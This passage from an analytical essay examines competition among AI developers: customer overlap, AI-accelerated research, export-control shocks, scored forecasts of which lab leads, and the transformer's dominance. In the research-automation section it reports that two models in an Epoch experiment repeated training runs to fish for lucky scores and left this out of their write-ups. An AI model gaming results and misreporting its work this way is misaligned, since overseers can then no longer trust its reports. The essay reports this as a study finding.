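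The overlap has grown a great deal since then. In October, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms, or about half of those that bought AI, must have paid both.

In the year to April, Anthropic's share of firms quadrupled while OpenAI's hardly changed, so most of Anthropic's new customers had either kept OpenAI or never used it. The lock-in Arthur described, in which each adopter chooses once, permanently, doesn't fit a market where half the buyers have both products. But a firm that pays for both can move its spending between them without changing the adoption figures, so a customer lead is easier to lose than the steady monthly percentages suggest.

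It is much harder to establish whether buyers copy one another. Kharazian describes the top 1% of spenders as highly correlated, and most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their managers may follow what similar companies do, as the Music Lab teenagers followed download counts, or they may just as well have the same needs and react separately to the same new model. Sales figures look alike in both cases, and there is only one software market, so researchers can't compare outcomes across eight separate copies as Music Lab did. If these firms imitate one another, a few early choices among several hundred buyers could move a large part of the industry's revenue.

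### AI that speeds up AI research

The loop that matters most for safety, in which a developer's models speed up its own research, doesn't need customers.

AI already does much of the programming. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, bases its argument partly on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. The time a skilled person would need for such tasks rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

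Finding a new idea and making it work is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether models could match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

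Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when results were compared after similar amounts of time, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A more generous comparison, which ignores that Sol's method slowed training down, would give it 35%. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Human researchers therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

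Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. So the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion in July from two case studies, each on an unpublished research question. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

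These are small tests of public models. Epoch's result concerns one technique, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The tests show that AI had not taken over the whole research process by the autumn of 2026. The loop could still exist, because a tool that only writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers faster.

Faster research would also make a short lead worth more. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lead is 3.5 points. If AI help doubles the pace, about the change METR found inside Anthropic, the same lead is 7 points. A rival that gets the same help three months later stays exactly three months behind, so measuring the lead only in time would miss that the rival faces a more capable competitor until then.

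### What helps rivals catch up

Developers learn from one another's published papers, and anyone can study a model once it is on sale or download it if its weights are public. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model along with a report on how it trained the model. A developer can slow its competitors' learning by keeping its best model unreleased, but then it gives up the revenue that would pay for the next one.

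People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has now overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Google looked like the natural winner in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer and had more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of it in the market for language models. Goldstein and Salib use this history to show that newcomers can enter. It also shows that inventing the winning technical approach doesn't guarantee a lead in using it.

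The companies that supply computing power have reasons to keep several developers in business. Google competes with OpenAI, yet in October it sold OpenAI large numbers of its own AI chips and began offering OpenAI's models through its cloud service. The chip designer Broadcom arranged and backed $63 billion of financing so that Anthropic could buy chips from Broadcom. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, has invested in Anthropic. A supplier that sells to every contender benefits whoever wins, and its sales make it harder for any one developer to pull far ahead. But when chips are scarce, a supplier must decide whom to serve first, and that choice could widen the gap between developers as easily as narrow it.

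A company that has fallen behind can also use money to catch up. By mid-October Rike and Buchanan judged that Meta had reached the frontier with two new Muse models, but they were less sure that businesses would buy them. Even if a company's models are good, customers need a reason to add another supplier.

### Shocks from outside the market

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. Fable 5 was still off the market on 26 June, when OpenAI began a limited release of its competing model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The public could not use Fable 5 for 19 of the roughly 86 days on which it held the top score.

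The order seems to have done Anthropic little lasting commercial harm. Its share of the firms on Ramp rose by 1.4 percentage points in June. That measure would be slow to show a problem, because it counts any firm that paid Anthropic during the month, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. But its annualised revenue also reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. A six-month ban, or one that began just as a rival released a much better coding tool, might have done more harm.

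In May, a forecaster who knew everything about both companies' models, costs and customers still could not have foreseen the order. It isn't part of any of the feedback loops or of Arthur's model, in which the only unpredictable thing is who arrives next. Elections can have a similar effect. After the Democrats won Congress in November, investors marked down SpaceX's AI business because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. Kharazian thought they had overreacted, since he had no evidence that business customers would leave.

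## Forecasts of the leading developer, scored

Many forecasters have published odds on which AI developer will lead, and some of those odds can now be scored because the contests have ended. Forecasts made up to three weeks ahead were good, but those made three months or more ahead were little better than giving every contender an equal chance.

### A scorecard from early 2026

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* tries to pick the company that will have the best AI systems at the end of the year, leaving commercial success aside. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published it early in 2026. The author ranked five developers from 1 (best) to 5 on five things that should matter:

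| | Model quality | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Plain average | Average with talent and automation counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.14 |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.29 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.57 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.71 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.29 |

Google has the best unweighted average, but the author ranked Anthropic first, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second, because talent and research automation seemed more important than the other factors. The article gives no exact weights. Anthropic overtakes Google once each of those two factors counts 1.75 times as much as each of the others, and the last column counts them twice. If they count three times as much, Google and OpenAI tie for second, which matches the author's ranking.

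The choice of weights therefore determined the answer. The weights were based on a theory of AI progress in which the developer that builds the best feedback loop between coding agents and research wins. Someone who thought computing power was decisive could have picked Google from the same ranks.

Ranks also don't show how large the gaps are. The author described Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied on model quality, yet the table ranks them 1, 2 and 3. If all three get a 2, doubling the weights leaves Anthropic and Google tied at 2.29.

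As of early December 2026, the pick looks reasonable but not clearly right. Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index and is about level with OpenAI on Epoch's, but Google leads on Arena and OpenAI leads on GDPx. The author was right that coming last on data and computing power wouldn't hold Anthropic back much. The author also thought xAI's huge computing clusters might let it surpass Google in training large models, but xAI hasn't yet produced a leading model.

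The pick is also weak evidence of foresight, because the author already thought Anthropic had the best model. Anyone who agreed could have made the same forecast by assuming that nothing would change. Someone who made that assumption using Arena's leaderboard would have picked Google, which was first at the end of January. FutureSearch gave no probability, so the pick has no Brier score.

### What a bet on the "best AI model" pays for

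Traders in prediction markets buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. On 13 October 2026, the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that traders on Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Google won, ending Anthropic's run of eight monthly wins, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026).

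These contracts pay out on a single ranking, the popular vote on Arena's text leaderboard, so OpenAI could have odds of less than 1% even though it held first place on Epoch's index throughout October. Under the rules of the year-end contract, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, Polymarket will check the leaderboard at noon on 31 December, with Arena's correction for the style of answers switched off. If two models tie exactly, the company that comes first in the alphabet wins.

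The company that won on Polymarket also led Epoch's index at only four of the 15 month-ends from August 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI led the index at most of those month-ends but never won on Polymarket. The market's prices were therefore a poor guide to which company had the most capable model.

A trader can also be right about the company and still lose money. Kalshi, a rival exchange, uses the same leaderboard but has a separate contract for each model it lists. In July, September and October 2026, none of the listed models came first, so no contract paid out. DeFi Rate warns that adding up the prices of the Claude contracts doesn't give the odds for Anthropic, because a Claude model that Kalshi hasn't listed could win.

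### Three weeks ahead and three months ahead

Forecasts are easier to compare fairly when they are all scored on the same five statements: Anthropic wins, Google wins, OpenAI wins, xAI wins, and anyone else wins. A forecast that gives each a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.16. The mid-October forecast was off by 0.30 on Google, 0.23 on Anthropic, and very little on the others, so its score is about (0.09 + 0.05)/5, or 0.03.

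The forecasts from the previous winter did much worse. According to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, Polymarket traders in late December 2025 gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance of leading at the end of June. Anthropic led on both dates. By 24 March, traders gave Anthropic a 97% chance of leading at the end of that month and a 57% chance for the end of June, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026). The June figure rose to 92% after Anthropic released Fable 5 that month, according to a list of trades beside Polymarket's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31*.

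Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, runs a recurring question titled *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*. When the version for 29 May 2026 opened in February, users gave Anthropic a 34% chance, Google 29.5% and xAI 22%. The longest-range forecast is from early January 2025, when Polymarket traders gave Google a 36% chance of leading at the end of that year and OpenAI 33%, according to *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025).

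| Forecast made | Contest date | Time ahead | Favourite | Winner | Brier score (equal chances: 0.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2026 | End of March | 1 week | Anthropic, 97% | Anthropic | Under 0.01 |
| Mid-June 2026 | End of June | 2 weeks | Anthropic, 92% | Anthropic | Under 0.01 |
| 13 October 2026 | End of October | 2½ weeks | Google, 70% | Google | 0.03 |
| Late December 2025 | End of March 2026 | 3 months | Google, 74% | Anthropic | At least 0.22 |
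| 24 March 2026 | End of June | 3 months | Anthropic, 57% | Anthropic | 0.07 |
| 11 February 2026 | 29 May | 3½ months | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic | 0.12 |
| Late December 2025 | End of June 2026 | 6 months | Google, 65% | Anthropic | At least 0.17 |
| Early January 2025 | End of December 2025 | 12 months | Google, 36% | Google | 0.11 |

Kubinec reported only Google's price for the two December 2025 forecasts. The scores for those forecasts are therefore the lowest possible, and they rest on the generous assumption that traders put all the remaining probability on Anthropic. The March prices for the end of June added up to 116%, so they were scaled down to 100% before scoring.

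The five forecasts made at least three months ahead average 0.14 at best. If traders gave Anthropic half of the probability they didn't put on Google in December, the average is 0.16, the same as the score for giving every developer an equal chance. The sample is small, and the two worst scores come from the same failure to foresee that Anthropic would overtake Google in February. Even so, the one-year forecast, which spread its probability widely, scored better than either of the confident forecasts from December 2025.

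Another crowd forecast probably did fairly well. About ten months before 13 November 2026, users of Good Judgment Open gave Google a 41% chance of being first on that date, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google led at the end of October and again on 24 November, so it was very likely first on the 13th too, which would give the forecast a score of 0.09. An earlier forecast on the same site did worse. Before the contest of 16 May 2025, users gave OpenAI 57% and no rival more than 14%, but by 27 May the site was reporting Google in first place.

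Most of the success of short-range forecasts comes from knowing who leads today. In DeFi Rate's monthly record, the previous month's winner won again 12 times out of 14. The winner from three months earlier won 8 times out of 12, and the winner from six months earlier won 2 times out of 9.

Traders seem to rely on the current leader even when forecasting distant dates, for which it is a much weaker guide. In early February, Kalshi's contract for the end of 2026 had Gemini as the favourite at 48%, according to Octagon AI, and Google's model was first on the leaderboard on 5 February. By 24 March, with Anthropic in front, Claude was at 48% and Gemini at 26%. In early April, Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* showed Claude at 51%. In mid-June, a thinly traded Polymarket contract put Google's chance at 14%, according to Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI model*. But on 24 November,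 Google held the top three places in the ranking that decides these contracts. If Google stays first until 31 December, the early February forecast will have been more accurate than the June one.

Traders also reacted strongly to individual releases. Kubinec reports that traders in Kalshi's 2025 contract broadly agreed on ChatGPT at first. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, before falling behind Gemini. The odds that a Chinese model would take first place passed 40% after DeepSeek released R1, then fell to about 2%. Forecasters had underrated DeepSeek before that release. Users answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a large language model* (2024) gave a 30% chance that a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within a year. R1 did so in January 2025, less than four months after the question opened.

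The leading models' scores are so close that a small improvement can change their order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the Arena scores in March as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. As with chess ratings, a model that leads by L points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−L/400)) of direct comparisons. Voters would therefore prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to xAI's about 51% of the time. Someone forecasting the leader three months ahead had to predict which company's unreleased models would gain a few points on the others.

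### A market and a panel disagree about coding

In late August 2026, Kalshi traders and an eight-member panel disagreed about which company would lead LiveBench's coding average on 31 December. LiveBench is a set of tests that changes its questions regularly. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic on Kalshi's contract. The panel, which the article describes as experts, had a median forecast of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI.

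Anthropic was ahead at the time, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 85.99 to 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had four of the top six models, and seven of the eight panellists noted that it hadn't yet released a GPT-5.6 model under its coding brand, Codex. They thought such a release was the event most likely to change the outcome. The traders' price stayed closer to the current ranking and had hardly moved since June, when Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62% and OpenAI at 31%.

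The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi hadn't listed would win. A model from Abacus.AI, a small company that had adapted Moonshot's freely available Kimi K3, was in fifth place. Someone who considers only the listed companies will miss this possibility, and every contract pays zero if an unlisted company wins.

One result won't show whether the traders or the panel judged better, because either outcome is quite likely under both forecasts. On the statement that Anthropic wins, the traders will score 0.16 and the panel 0.42 if it's true. If it's false, the traders will score 0.36 and the panel 0.12.

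### Who will build artificial general intelligence first?

A monthly popularity vote matters much less for safety than which company first reaches a decisive capability. The closest thing to a public forecast of that is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks its users who will get there first. Its percentages in *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) can be compared with those that Metaculus displayed in June 2026:

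| | August 2025 (61 forecasters) | June 2026 (78 forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% |

Anthropic gained eight points in ten months, nearly all of them from companies outside the top three. Alphabet stayed the favourite even though it lost the Arena lead and fell behind on Epoch's index in that time. These forecasters therefore reacted much less to recent rankings than the traders did, perhaps because they expected AGI to be years away and gave more weight to Google's money, data and chips. The Information found that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was also the favourite in two markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

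No company was above 35%, so by these forecasts, a safety plan that depends on one particular company getting there first is more likely than not to have chosen the wrong one. Even if the June percentages are exactly right, their expected Brier score over the six possible answers is about 0.127, only 9% better than the 0.139 from treating all six as equally likely.

Metaculus won't be able to score the forecast until someone builds AGI, and the question stays open until 2075. The forecast comes from a few dozen volunteers with no result to learn from, and nobody can yet tell whether they are well calibrated or badly wrong.

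### Is the pace of progress easier to forecast?

Forecasters of the field as a whole have a better reputation. In a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
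| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

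The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, and those for the other benchmarks were roughly right. Some forecasters had help because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, only partly because its starting figure was out of date. Epoch AI puts actual starting revenue at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which even from that base would have given $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. The forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI and still underestimated how quickly customers would pay for it.

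The survey's forecasters also did badly on its yes-or-no questions, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although the same forecasters had predicted benchmark scores very well.

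That suggests the contrast comes partly from the form of the question. A forecast of 60% for a benchmark that reaches 72.6% counts as fairly close, but a forecast that picks the wrong company gets no credit, even if that company lost narrowly.

Forecasters can predict the top score well even when they can't predict which company will achieve it. Suppose three equally strong companies will each release a model a year from now with the same expected score, and that forecasts of each score have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. No forecaster can then have more than a one-in-three chance of naming the leader, which is no better than guessing. But the top score will have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points, because if one company disappoints, another will probably do well. That makes for an excellent forecast on an index that rises by 14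 points a year.

If one company has an expected advantage of three points, its chance of coming first rises to about 63%, even though forecasters are no more skilled. Pace is therefore easier to forecast than the leader when the companies are close together, but not necessarily when one is far ahead.

This advantage also shrinks at long range. In June 2026, Metaculus's central estimate for the arrival of AGI was December 2032. By October it was November 2030, about two years earlier. The percentages for who would build AGI first had moved more slowly between August 2025 and June 2026.

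The annual State of AI Report has a longer record of graded forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. It lists "picking the right trend and the wrong protagonist" as a typical mistake and gives a prediction about Apple and on-device AI as the clearest example. Its predictions about companies' products, adoption and behaviour scored highest of any topic, at 75% with half credit for partial successes, compared with 63% for research. With only ten predictions about industry and sixteen about research, that difference could easily be chance. The record does show that company behaviour is sometimes predictable, but predicting which company will come first is a narrower and harder problem.

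### Skill and luck

Some people foresaw the winners. Polymarket traders had Google narrowly ahead for 2025 nearly a year before it won. Kubinec notes that traders favoured Gemini well before the release of Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI's management. In December 2024, when OpenAI was first, Good Judgment Open asked who would lead the following November. The best of the 67 forecasters beat the crowd by a wide margin.

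The best of 67 forecasters would look impressive even if all of them were guessing. If 421 people each picked one of five companies at random, about 84 would be right. About 17 would be right twice in a row, and three or four would be right three times in a row and could give a convincing explanation for what was only luck.

The chance that a forecaster with a run of correct picks is skilled depends on how common skill is. Suppose one forecaster in twenty can name the winner half the time, and the rest guess at random among five companies. Someone who gets one contest right has a 12% chance of being one of the skilled forecasters. After two in a row the chance is 25%, after three it is 45%, and after five it is 84%. FutureSearch says it has forecast the frontier labs' results accurately since mid-2024. That record would be better evidence of skill than its one pick for 2026, but only if it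 includes the wrong forecasts as well as the right ones.

Repeated success on many questions is the best sign of skill. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting professionally, came 3rd in the AI Digest survey. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. If rankings were pure luck, the chance that three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top tenth would be about one in a thousand.

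The real odds are less remarkable, because the project named only staff who had agreed to share their results. Colleagues also tend to hold similar views, so if one of them is right, all three probably are. The results probably still reflect some skill, and the 2026 survey will test it again. But the 2025 questions covered benchmark scores, combined revenue, risk ratings and public opinion, and none was about which company would lead. Someone could therefore do very well on this survey and be no better than others at predicting the leader.

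A successful bet may also mean that the trader had private information. Kubinec reports that a group of prediction-market users collected over $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, raising suspicions that they knew the company's plans. Kubinec doubts it, since few employees would risk their jobs for a few thousand dollars. Inside knowledge of a release date would make prices more accurate a few weeks ahead but would be much less useful for predicting which company will lead a year later.

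There may never be enough results to separate skill from luck in forecasts of the leader. If the panel's 35% for Anthropic on the coding leaderboard were exactly right, its expected Brier score would be better than that of the traders, who gave 60%, by 0.0625 per contest. But the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 from one contest to the next, so it would take nearly 60 independent contests for the panel's expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. The monthly markets produce twelve results a year, but the same company usually wins several in a row, so these amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests.

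## Which technical approach will win, and the safety research that depends on the answer

For most of a decade, it has been easy to predict the next year's leading technical approach, though hard to predict the leading company. As far as outsiders can tell, the best language models have been transformers every year since 2018. But the transformer was invented in 2017, so nobody could have named it before then. Safety researchers who commit to a topic for five or ten years have to ask whether an approach that doesn't exist yet could take over in that time.

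### How the transformer displaced recurrent networks

In the mid-2010s, the standard network for language was recurrent. It read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, a list of numbers that it updated at each word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current word and hₜ₋₁ is the summary of everything before it. A chip can't start on word 500 until it has finished word 499, so a processor built to do thousands of calculations at once is mostly idle during training. Information from the first word also has to pass through 499 updates before it can affect word 500.

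Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their design, the transformer, each word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines how much of the second word's value flows into the first:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, dₖ is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, in "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", suppose the scaled scores between "it" and the words "trophy", "case" and "big" are 2, 1 and 0, and the other words get negligible weight. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "trophy". The network learns to produce these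 weights during training and can calculate them for every word at the same time.

The drawback is that attention has to compare every word with every other. For a text of n words and a network of width d, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd², so the ratio between them is n/d. At the original width of 512, attention needs a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence and almost 200 times as many for a 100,000-word book.

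This hardly mattered in 2017, when the task was translating sentences. On a standard English–German test, the large transformer scored 28.4 on a measure of overlap with human translations, against 26.4 for the best previous system, and used less than a third of the computation. A smaller version scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight graphics chips. The smaller version did worse than several rivals on English–French, so the transformer's early lead was less complete than people now remember.

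OpenAI and Google built general language models on the transformer design in 2018, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. That year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that transformers made better use of long passages than recurrent networks of similar size, which suggests that faster training wasn't their only advantage.

Transformers have been the dominant approach for nine years. If something has held for n years and we know nothing else about it, a rule that goes back to Laplace puts the chance that it holds for k more at (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This gives transformers a 91% chance of staying dominant for the next year and a 71% chance for the next four. These numbers are only a starting point, because the rule doesn't account for anything people know about rival approaches. Still, no developer's lead in capabilities has looked nearly as secure as the transformer's dominance.

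### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase to describe when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary parts by 1989, including backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's connections. But networks with many layers were impractical to train, because their computation consists mostly of huge numbers of identical multiplications, while ordinary processors handle varied instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at this kind of arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year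 later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, languages suited to logical rules and awkward for neural networks.

Suppose a new design needs only a third as many calculations as a transformer to reach the same result, but existing chips do those calculations at a tenth of the speed. Training it would take more than three times as long, so a laboratory comparing the two on its own machines would reasonably conclude that the new design is worse. Chip makers are unlikely to correct this. Hooker reports that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore build for approaches that have already succeeded, which makes those approaches even cheaper, much like the increasing returns in Arthur's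 model.

Hooker's evidence from the 2010s is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. No one knows whether they would have worked well on suitable chips, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

The transformer fits her account only in part. Neural networks were lucky that gamers had paid for GPUs, but Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to run in parallel. They also list three earlier networks built to reduce sequential computation. In 2016 a well-informed forecaster could have said that the next successful design would make full use of GPUs, but would have found it much harder to pick the transformer from the candidates.

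Recent papers mostly extend the argument to the transformer's present position. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a loop in which a design that trains efficiently attracts benchmarks, better tools and investment, until its popularity looks like proof that it was theoretically inevitable. The paper adds that this doesn't show the alternatives were better. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of how the loop affects a challenger. It proposes a network based on local computation that might suit a future kind of chip, but the network is trained as an ordinary convolutional network so that it can use today's GPUs.

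Other work suggests the lock-in is weaker than it sounds. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), chip makers adapted their products only after a new class of model had become established, and Nvidia didn't design its A100 chip for diffusion models, the type behind most image generators. Diffusion models still succeeded, so a new approach doesn't always need its own hardware, though it must run tolerably on chips designed for other uses. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds no single best chip, with GPUs preferred for flexible training and more specialised designs for fast or high-volume use. But those chips all serve one approach, so their variety doesn't obviously help the others.

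People can also change the hardware deliberately. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to develop algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available and so create a market for them. There is a precedent in *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, a newsletter from November 2026, where the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls asking Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for help with training neural networks on GPUs. Huang gave Ng's teams resources and turned the company towards deep learning long before most people thought it was a good idea. A forecaster studying algorithms at the time would have had no reason to consider Huang's decisions.

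### What experts expected

For decades, most experts expected too little of neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, mainstream researchers tried to write down knowledge as symbols and rules. In essays that Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson collected in the early 1980s, some researchers argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. They were right, but they couldn't have known that graphics chips developed for video games would provide that parallel computing.

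Hooker doubted in 2020 that scaling would be enough. She pointed to falling returns from larger networks in many subfields, put the cost of training GPT-3 at over $12 million, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. She also observed that brains use vastly less energy, which is still true. Developers nevertheless went on to spend far more, and the models kept improving.

Language researchers were just as doubtful. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey conducted in the months before ChatGPT's release, only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, even with all the computing power and data that could exist this century. Half thought some problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 51% thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Thirty per cent expected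 funding and jobs to fall by at least half within ten years.

The respondents also misjudged each other's views. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree about scaling, which was the largest error in the survey. Those who were completely confident in such guesses made the largest errors on average. Someone who tried to forecast by following expert opinion would therefore have been wrong about both the opinion and the outcome.

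As of December 2026, the doubts about scaling look much too strong, and money has poured into the field. But the survey asked about *established* techniques, and developers have since added a lot to them. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 are transformers trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end. He was right that the main gains would start to come from elsewhere, but progress did not slow, and the top score on Epoch's index then rose more than twice as fast as it had in mid-2024.

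François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, was harsher in 2024. He argued that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Within months, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on his test, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. That counts against the idea that language models were a dead end, but o3 also worked through new problems at length instead of answering from memory, which Chollet had thought necessary. Here too, nobody can check whether a different approach would have got further by now.

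The most often cited survey is in AAAI (2025), a panel report published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The article's headline mentions only language models, but the survey question covered all current AI approaches. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half in North America, so the survey may not represent the people building the largest models.

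This forecast is still open, since there is no agreement that anyone has built AGI. Some of the reasons for it have weakened. The panel had found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, but AI agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies their real disagreement as whether improvements carry over to new kinds of problem. Mathematics now provides strong evidence that AI can help produce new results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and that a computer checked the proof. Human researchers still chose the problems and supplied initial strategies.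 Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well because a machine can check the answers, so progress there is weaker evidence of progress in learning on the job or handling physical objects.

It may never be clear whether the forecast was right. If a future system combines a transformer, reinforcement learning and some new form of memory, people will disagree about whether current approaches scaled or needed a breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the likely design of human-level AI "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". It says development might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or might reach the limits of the current approach by then.

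### The present rivals

A rival *displaces* the current approach if the best general systems no longer depend on what it replaced. The current approach *absorbs* a rival if developers add the new idea to models that otherwise stay much the same, as they did with reinforcement learning. For the four main rivals, the difference would look like this:

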